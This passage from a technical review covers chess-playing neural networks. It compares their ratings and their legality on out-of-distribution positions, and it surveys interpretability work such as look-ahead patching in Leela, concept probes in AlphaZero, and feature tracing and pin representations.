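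Search makes the network's quality matter less. Leela-CF led the older convolutional network by 298 rating points when neither used search. When each guided Leela's full search, the lead was between 105 and 112 points over three sets of 2,000 games. Nearly half of those games were draws, which also tends to shrink rating differences.

### Positions outside the training data

Strong play on familiar positions doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the rules. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on data from Ruoss and colleagues to predict Stockfish's best move from FEN. The researchers first removed every position in which one side had more pieces of a type than it starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour, which can happen only after a pawn promotes. They then tested the network on these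 and stranger positions, without restricting it to legal moves.

| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

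The network handles the rules much better than the strategy. On the puzzles with promoted pieces, its only illegal moves were 4 moves of pinned pieces, in the 342 positions with a pin. The low agreement on starting positions is partly harmless, since many opening moves are equally good.

Even so, rare illegal moves add up over a game. The network's moves were legal 99.36% of the time in complete Chess960 games. If errors were independent, 23% of 40-move games would contain at least one illegal move. This looks milder than the failures of move-string models after random openings, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. No study appears to have tested a board-input network against an opponent that searches for moves that provoke illegal replies, as Balogh and Jelasity did with move-string models.

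Tang raises a different doubt, about whether puzzle scores measure understanding of chess at all. Tang trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter network, on pairs of a position and its best move, mostly from Lichess puzzles. On puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to three moves, the best version found the right move 84.6% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the base version of ChessGPT, which has about 3 billion parameters. It also scored 70.3% on 20 types of puzzle, compared with a published 53.6% for C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model trained to reason about chess.

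Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. The comparison shows that a model can score highly on puzzles without being large or having general knowledge. It is weaker evidence about how the larger models find their moves, because KinGPT was trained on 13 million puzzles from the same database as the test, and the C1-4B scores come from a different sample of puzzles.

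### What the list of moves adds

A FEN line contains nearly everything a perfect player needs. It mainly lacks a record of earlier positions, which matters because a game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times.

This hurt the board-input networks' results in some games. Ruoss and colleagues had a program check whether each move would cause a third repetition and, if so, set that move's value to 50%, but the network still couldn't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition. The transformer in the out-of-distribution tests had no such check, and its opponents on Lichess often drew by repetition.

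Earlier moves are more useful for predicting people's moves, because they carry signs of skill and habit. When Monroe and colleagues added seven earlier positions to the small Maia-3, its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, but using 31 brought no further gain. The benefit was greatest for low-rated players and shrank steadily as ratings rose, probably because weaker players are less consistent and their recent moves are a better guide to their next ones. Style is another clue, since earlier research reliably identified players from just a few games.

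### Why the ratings don't compare directly

The studies above measure ratings against different groups of opponents, so the same player can have very different ratings.

| Player | One rating | Another rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2299 against Lichess bots | 2895 against people on Lichess |
| Maia-1100 | About 1600 on Lichess | 2220 in ChessArena |
| Move-trained network in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* | 2000 as White | 1301 over both colours |

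Ruoss and colleagues give three possible reasons for the first gap. People resign in lost positions, while bots play on and sometimes benefit from the network's indecision. People on Lichess seldom play bots, so few games connect the two groups' ratings. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

Many studies anchor their ratings to Stockfish's weaker levels, but estimates of those levels' strength differ. For level 0, officially rated 1320, the out-of-distribution study cites estimates of 1350 to 1440.

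Two networks trained on the same Stockfish labels show how large the resulting differences may be. The transformer in the out-of-distribution tests agrees with Stockfish's best move in 56.3% of held-out positions and finished between Stockfish levels 2 and 3, which *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* rates at 1608 and 1742. That paper's board-trained network agrees with Stockfish only slightly more often, but it was rated 2680, close to level 9. A few points of accuracy are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 1,000 Elo. Different conditions for Stockfish, such as its thinking time, could explain much of it, although the networks' training also differed.

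Online and over-the-board ratings also belong to separate rating pools. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* describes its Llama model as stronger than about 90% of human grandmasters, but acknowledges that ratings measured against weakened Stockfish are not equivalent to those of FIDE, the international chess federation, so the comparison is unreliable. Full-strength engines have their own scale too. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish 3652 and Leela 3444 on a list based on games between engines.

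The method of calculation matters as well. Some studies update the rating after each game:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + K(S - E)$$

Here $S$ is the score, $E$ the expected score and $K$ a constant that sets the size of each change. If $K$ is 4, more than half of any error in the starting rating remains after 100 games against opponents of similar strength. Tang objects that ChessLLM, another language model trained on chess positions, received its published rating this way, with an undisclosed $K$. Tang calculates a rating of 1530 from the match results. ChessLLM also had up to ten attempts at each move, which tournament players do not get.

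### General-purpose language models

Some general-purpose language models have learned to play chess from game records in their training text, the best known being OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Given a game in PGN, it continues the record as a move-string model would. Ruoss and colleagues measured its rating at 1755 against Lichess bots and found that it solved 66.5% of the puzzles in their test set. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* attributes this strength to direct prediction of the next move rather than to reasoning in words.

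*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 later models in more than 800 games. In most games the models received the board in FEN, but in "Blindfold" mode they received only the moves so far. The table shows how often models chose a legal move in each mode when they weren't given a list of legal moves.

| Model | Board given (%) | Moves only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 68.7 |
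| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5 | 44.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking | 90.7 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 |

The first four models reason at length before answering, and all of them did worse without the board. Liu and colleagues read the responses of DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao and found that both tried to reconstruct the position, which became harder as games grew longer. GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move, which may be why its score hardly changed. Chess-GPT, a 50-million-parameter model trained only on game records, chooses a legal move 99.8% of the time when given only the moves.

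None of the 13 models beat Maia-1100, which imitates amateur players. ChessArena uses its own rating scale, on which a player that chose legal moves at random was rated 1524, mostly because every player started at 1500.

Newer models are stronger. *Game Arena* (2026) ranked ten leading models as of February 2026 in text-based chess, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview first at 1325 and Grok 4 at 773. These ratings are also internal, so 1325 doesn't mean the model plays like Stockfish level 0. The models differed mainly in the quality of their middlegame and endgame decisions. When a model chose an illegal move, it had to try again.

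*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rates several models on a scale tied to Lichess. Its own 4-billion-parameter model, Queen, reached 2697, over 600 points above OpenAI's Sol and over 450 above Google's Gemini, both set to high reasoning effort. Each model played only 32 games, so the ratings are uncertain by up to about 120 points either way for a player who scores near 50%.

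The language model Queen gets most of its strength from a network that sees the board. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026), Queen contains a network from Leela Chess Zero that is rated 2987 by itself. The language model puts that network's judgement into words. Without the Leela network, Queen lost all 32 games.

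## What has been found inside networks that are given the board?

Researchers have found signals for human chess concepts, threats, pins and future moves inside networks that receive the board. The strongest evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero's policy network, which proposes moves. In many tactical puzzles that it solves, its choice of move depends on information about a move two turns ahead. The evidence about pins is weaker, because a control edit changed one network's output more than the pin edit did.

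### What changes when the position is the input

In Leela and Maia-3, each token is a square, so a researcher can pick one square, colour the others by how much attention weight a head gives them, and read the result as a chess diagram. In a move-string model, each token is a move or part of one, so an attention weight links two moments in a game. Leela and Maia-3 also receive the positions of the pieces as input, so researchers can start by looking for threats and plans.

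Monroe and colleagues used this to compare the two parts of Maia-3's attention scores, the ordinary term and the geometric bias. They ran 30,000 Lichess positions through the network and took each square's 64 scores, one for every square on the board.

| Average correlation between sets of scores | Geometric bias | Ordinary term |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
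| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The bias depends mostly on the square, as do the lines along which pieces move. The ordinary term depends mostly on the position, and it favours much the same squares whichever square the scores are for. The bias still adapts to the game. In one head of Leela-CF, it covers many kinds of piece movement early on and mainly king moves late in the game.

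They also trained a sparse network with 8,192 features on Maia-3's MLPs. Many features respond to forks and pins, and activate most strongly on the squares involved. Some features were hard to interpret from a list of positions but became clear once the researchers saw which squares were active. This is an advantage over Chess-GPT, whose features are active at characters in the text rather than at squares. The researchers interpreted the features by inspecting examples, which is a weaker test than measuring how often each interpretation holds.

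### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early study. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so any human concepts inside it must have developed without human examples. The researchers trained linear probes for the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation and for 116 concepts of their own, such as whether the player has both bishops or a pawn pinned to the king. They repeated this at each of the network's 20 blocks and at many points during a million training steps, which showed when and at what depth the probes could detect each concept.

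For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw input and on the untrained network, and often stayed poor until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly with depth and usually levelled off by block 10. The team infers that the later blocks either choose the move or compute things outside its list of concepts. In Chess-GPT, by comparison, probes read the position itself most accurately only about three quarters of the way through the network.

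Some concepts became harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations later in training. A probe predicted Stockfish's threat score with increasing accuracy at first, then less accurately as AlphaZero grew stronger. Because the probe measures only agreement with Stockfish's formula, the decline could mean that AlphaZero had come to represent threats differently.

The probe for Stockfish's total score also gave an early hint of look-ahead. Its largest errors included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish did, and White could capture Black's queen in all of them. Stockfish's formula probably still counted the queen, while the network's activations reflected the queen's likely loss. McGrath and colleagues caution that probes show correlation but don't establish causation.

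Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people might not have. They used AlphaZero's search to find pairs of continuations, one that it preferred and one that it rejected, and computed a sparse vector $v$ that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. The vector therefore describes a plan instead of a single position. Four top grandmasters studied example positions for such concepts and afterwards found AlphaZero's moves more often. With only four players, this is a demonstration that teaching is possible, not a measure of how well it works.

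*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern across layers in the searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. It probed the network for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts. Probe accuracy reached 85% in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Probes trained on ordinary chess were also less accurate on Chess960 positions. For knight outposts, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

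The researchers conclude that the network's deeper layers drift away from human concepts, but their probes may have missed concepts that are still there. A probe with 1,024 inputs needs many examples, and their main collection has only 1,500 positions in total, while McGrath and colleagues used at least 50,000 for each concept. The researchers also read the activations at the token used to predict a move's value. By layer 15, that token may carry mostly the value, and the concepts could remain readable at other tokens. The same caution applies to Balogh and Jelasity's last-layer tests on move-string models.

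### A move two turns ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela's network looks ahead to future moves when it runs only once, without a search program. The version they studied had 15 layers and 109 million parameters. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. On the third move, counting both players' moves, White's rook goes from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network finds the knight sacrifice by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of g6.

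To test this, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept alterations that made the winning move bad in Leela's evaluation but hardly changed the output of a much smaller network, so that the difference would be subtle. They then ran Leela on the original position, replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered position, and measured the drop in the log odds of the winning move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

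The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's destination in the middle layers, and the first move's destination in the last layers. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the two destinations, the most influential of the remaining 61 squares lowered them by 0.55.

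One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, seems to carry this information from the later move to the earlier one. In the example, it would pass information from h4 to g6. The researchers set the single attention weight linking the two moves' squares to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this cut the log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

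Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The team found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from drawing information from its destination square, except for the link to the square the rook came from. In longer puzzles, blocking the heads for the matching piece cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

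Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move. Given the first move's destination $t_1$, it scores each square $y$ as a possible destination for the third:

$$\mathrm{score}(y) = h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c$$

Here $h_y$ is the activation vector on square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The formula has the same form as an attention score between two squares. A similar formula then finds the starting square. The probe reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela.

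### Where the look-ahead result holds

The 92% applies to a narrow set of positions. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500 that met three conditions:

- The smaller network gave none of the player's correct moves more than 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The opponent's reply was easy to predict.

These conditions make the third move predictable in principle and select for puzzles that Leela already solves. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

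Most of the puzzles are also sacrifices. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player just moved to, compared with 47% before the selection. All the effects were weaker in the other 17%, where the single attention weight mattered less than the rest of the head. In the conference version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues report that the findings also hold for Leela's value output, probably because the value and policy outputs share most of their layers.

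*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still read these, but less accurately the further ahead the move was, and the seventh seems close to the limit. The same head in layer 12 also carried information back from these later moves. This was strongest when the opponent captured a piece on the square the piece had just reached, whether at the start of the line or later. That head mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in those that don't.

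Cruz also tested 609 positions in which Leela was split between two good moves. Disrupting the activations on the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as expected if the network compares the two lines. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The head favors one pattern of captures, so a learned rule about sacrifices is a serious alternative explanation to general look-ahead.

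### Solutions that the last layers discard

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though a middle layer favours the winning move. The researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 of these puzzles. The third move's destination still had an outsized effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Leela therefore seems to look ahead in these positions, but the look-ahead doesn't determine its output.

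About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move, so the training objective does not explain Leela's choices.

They attribute the failures to a preference for safe play in the late layers. To test this, they reduced the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats. At layer 13, this raised the share of ordinary puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. But with the edit, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so some of the benefit may come from a general push towards forcing moves, which are usually right in puzzles, rather than from recovering a solution the network had already found.

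Leela's playing strength also appears mostly in its late layers. When the researchers applied the output step after each layer, the resulting players were rated 993 after layer 5, 1117 after layer 11 and 2268 at the end. The 2021 move-string model's top choice likewise tended to settle only in the last three layers.

### Tracing one decision

Most of this work starts with a concept or square that the researchers chose in advance. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow a decision through all of a newer Leela network. They trained sparse substitutes for its components. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and reproduces its output from a few active features:

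$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D$$

Top-$K$ keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A transcoder, unlike a sparse autoencoder, imitates a computation. A second kind of substitute imitates attention, and each of its features also shows which squares that feature uses.

The team then wrote a rule for what a feature seems to mark and checked it with a program. In the table, precision and recall measure how well a feature's activations match its rule.

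| What the rule tests | Layer | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight is on the square | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The player's bishop can reach the square | 8 | 98.7 | 85.8 |
| An opposing rook defends the square along its row | 0 | 99.3 | 23.8 |
| The player's queen or rook can give check there | 13 | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| The opposing queen threatens mate in one there | 1 | 67.0 | 10.0 |

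Features for simple facts about the board match their rules closely, while features for tactical ideas match less well. The team suggests that low recall may mean one concept is split among several narrower features. A label can also be more specific than the rule used to test it. For example, the team calls the fourth feature a checkmate target, but its rule tests only for check.

To trace a decision, Lin and colleagues removed each active feature in turn and recorded how much the probability of a move changed. They kept the most influential features and measured how removing each one affected the later ones. In their main example, White can immediately checkmate by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture on g7.

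The queen on h7 needs the support of the bishop on d3, or Black's king could capture it. Three attention features pass information from d3 to h7, and cutting that link in all three lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 23.4%. Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend h7. When the researchers copied the feature for rook defence onto h7, as though the rook did defend it, the probability fell to 9.3%.

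They also found that White's own pawn on g2 made Leela less likely to choose the mating move. Removing the pawn from the input raised that move's probability to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that marks a pawn there raised it to 90.6%. Their explanation is that the pawn leads Leela to overrate defensive considerations, but tests of the intermediate steps give this limited support. Weakening a feature related to queen exchanges raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 points, and making g7 look vulnerable lowered that of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Most of the 62-point change remains unexplained.

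A broader test supports the idea that Leela evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. For each position, the team compared the 100 features that most influenced each of Leela's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, and by 1.6% when Leela clearly favoured one move.

No one has traced a decision this fully in a move-string model. Mei proposes an algorithm for how such a model computes the board, a step that comes before choosing a move. Davis and colleagues edited a move-string model through autoencoder features, with negligible effect on play. Their result can't be fairly compared with the Leela result, because Lin and colleagues chose their example by hand, while Davis and colleagues averaged over a very large number of edits.

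### Pins and a placebo

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) studies absolute pins (pins to the king) in the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues. A linear probe detected pins much better than a probe on the raw board, a probe on an untrained network, or a probe trained on random labels. Pins were hard to read in Chess-GPT, so a network that receives the board may represent them more clearly, but the two studies used different tests.

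The researchers then took the average difference between activations with and without a pin. Editing the network along that direction changed its predicted chances of winning. Two controls weaken the conclusion that the network uses its representation of pins, which this result would show by the usual standard.

One control used a placebo direction for a broader concept, a king on the same line as an enemy bishop, rook or queen. Every absolute pin includes this alignment, but the alignment can occur without a pin. An edit of the same size along the placebo direction had a larger effect than the pin edit, although the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The pin edit's effect is therefore not evidence that pins have a special role, but it doesn't rule one out, since the network may use both the alignment and the pin.

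The recommended move, which was the other control, rarely changed. The network divides the chance of winning into 128 ranges, each less than one percentage point wide. If it rates one move at 62% and another at 57%, and an edit lowers both by three points, both predictions land in new ranges but the first move still ranks higher. Counting changed ranges can therefore make an edit look far more important than it is for play.

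The board edits by Karvonen and by Davis and colleagues changed which moves the move-string models chose, so they pass the second test. But Davis and colleagues did not include a related placebo among their controls, so the first test remains unresolved.

The pin study also found that edits had the most effect at a different layer from the one where probes read pins best, in both the 270-million-parameter network and a 9-million-parameter version. The same mismatch appears in the move-string models.

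### Look-ahead in move-string models

No study appears to have tested a move-string model for look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues treat board tracking in such models as a separate question from theirs. Their method doesn't transfer directly, because a move-string model has no token for each square, such as h4, whose activations a researcher could replace.

Researchers could test whether a model looks ahead by editing its internal representation of the board. Suppose the model is about to play a knight sacrifice on g6 that leads to mate only because the rook on d4 can later reach h4. A researcher could remove that rook from the represented position and leave the text unchanged. If the model looks ahead, the probability of the sacrifice should fall more than it does when the researcher removes a piece that plays no part in the mate. A learned habit of sacrificing near an exposed king could cause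 some of this drop, so the test should also include positions where the rook is present but an opposing piece guards h4.

The model would have to be strong enough to find such sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles that a small Leela network fails to solve. Chess-GPT plays at about 1550 on the Lichess scale and may solve too few of them.
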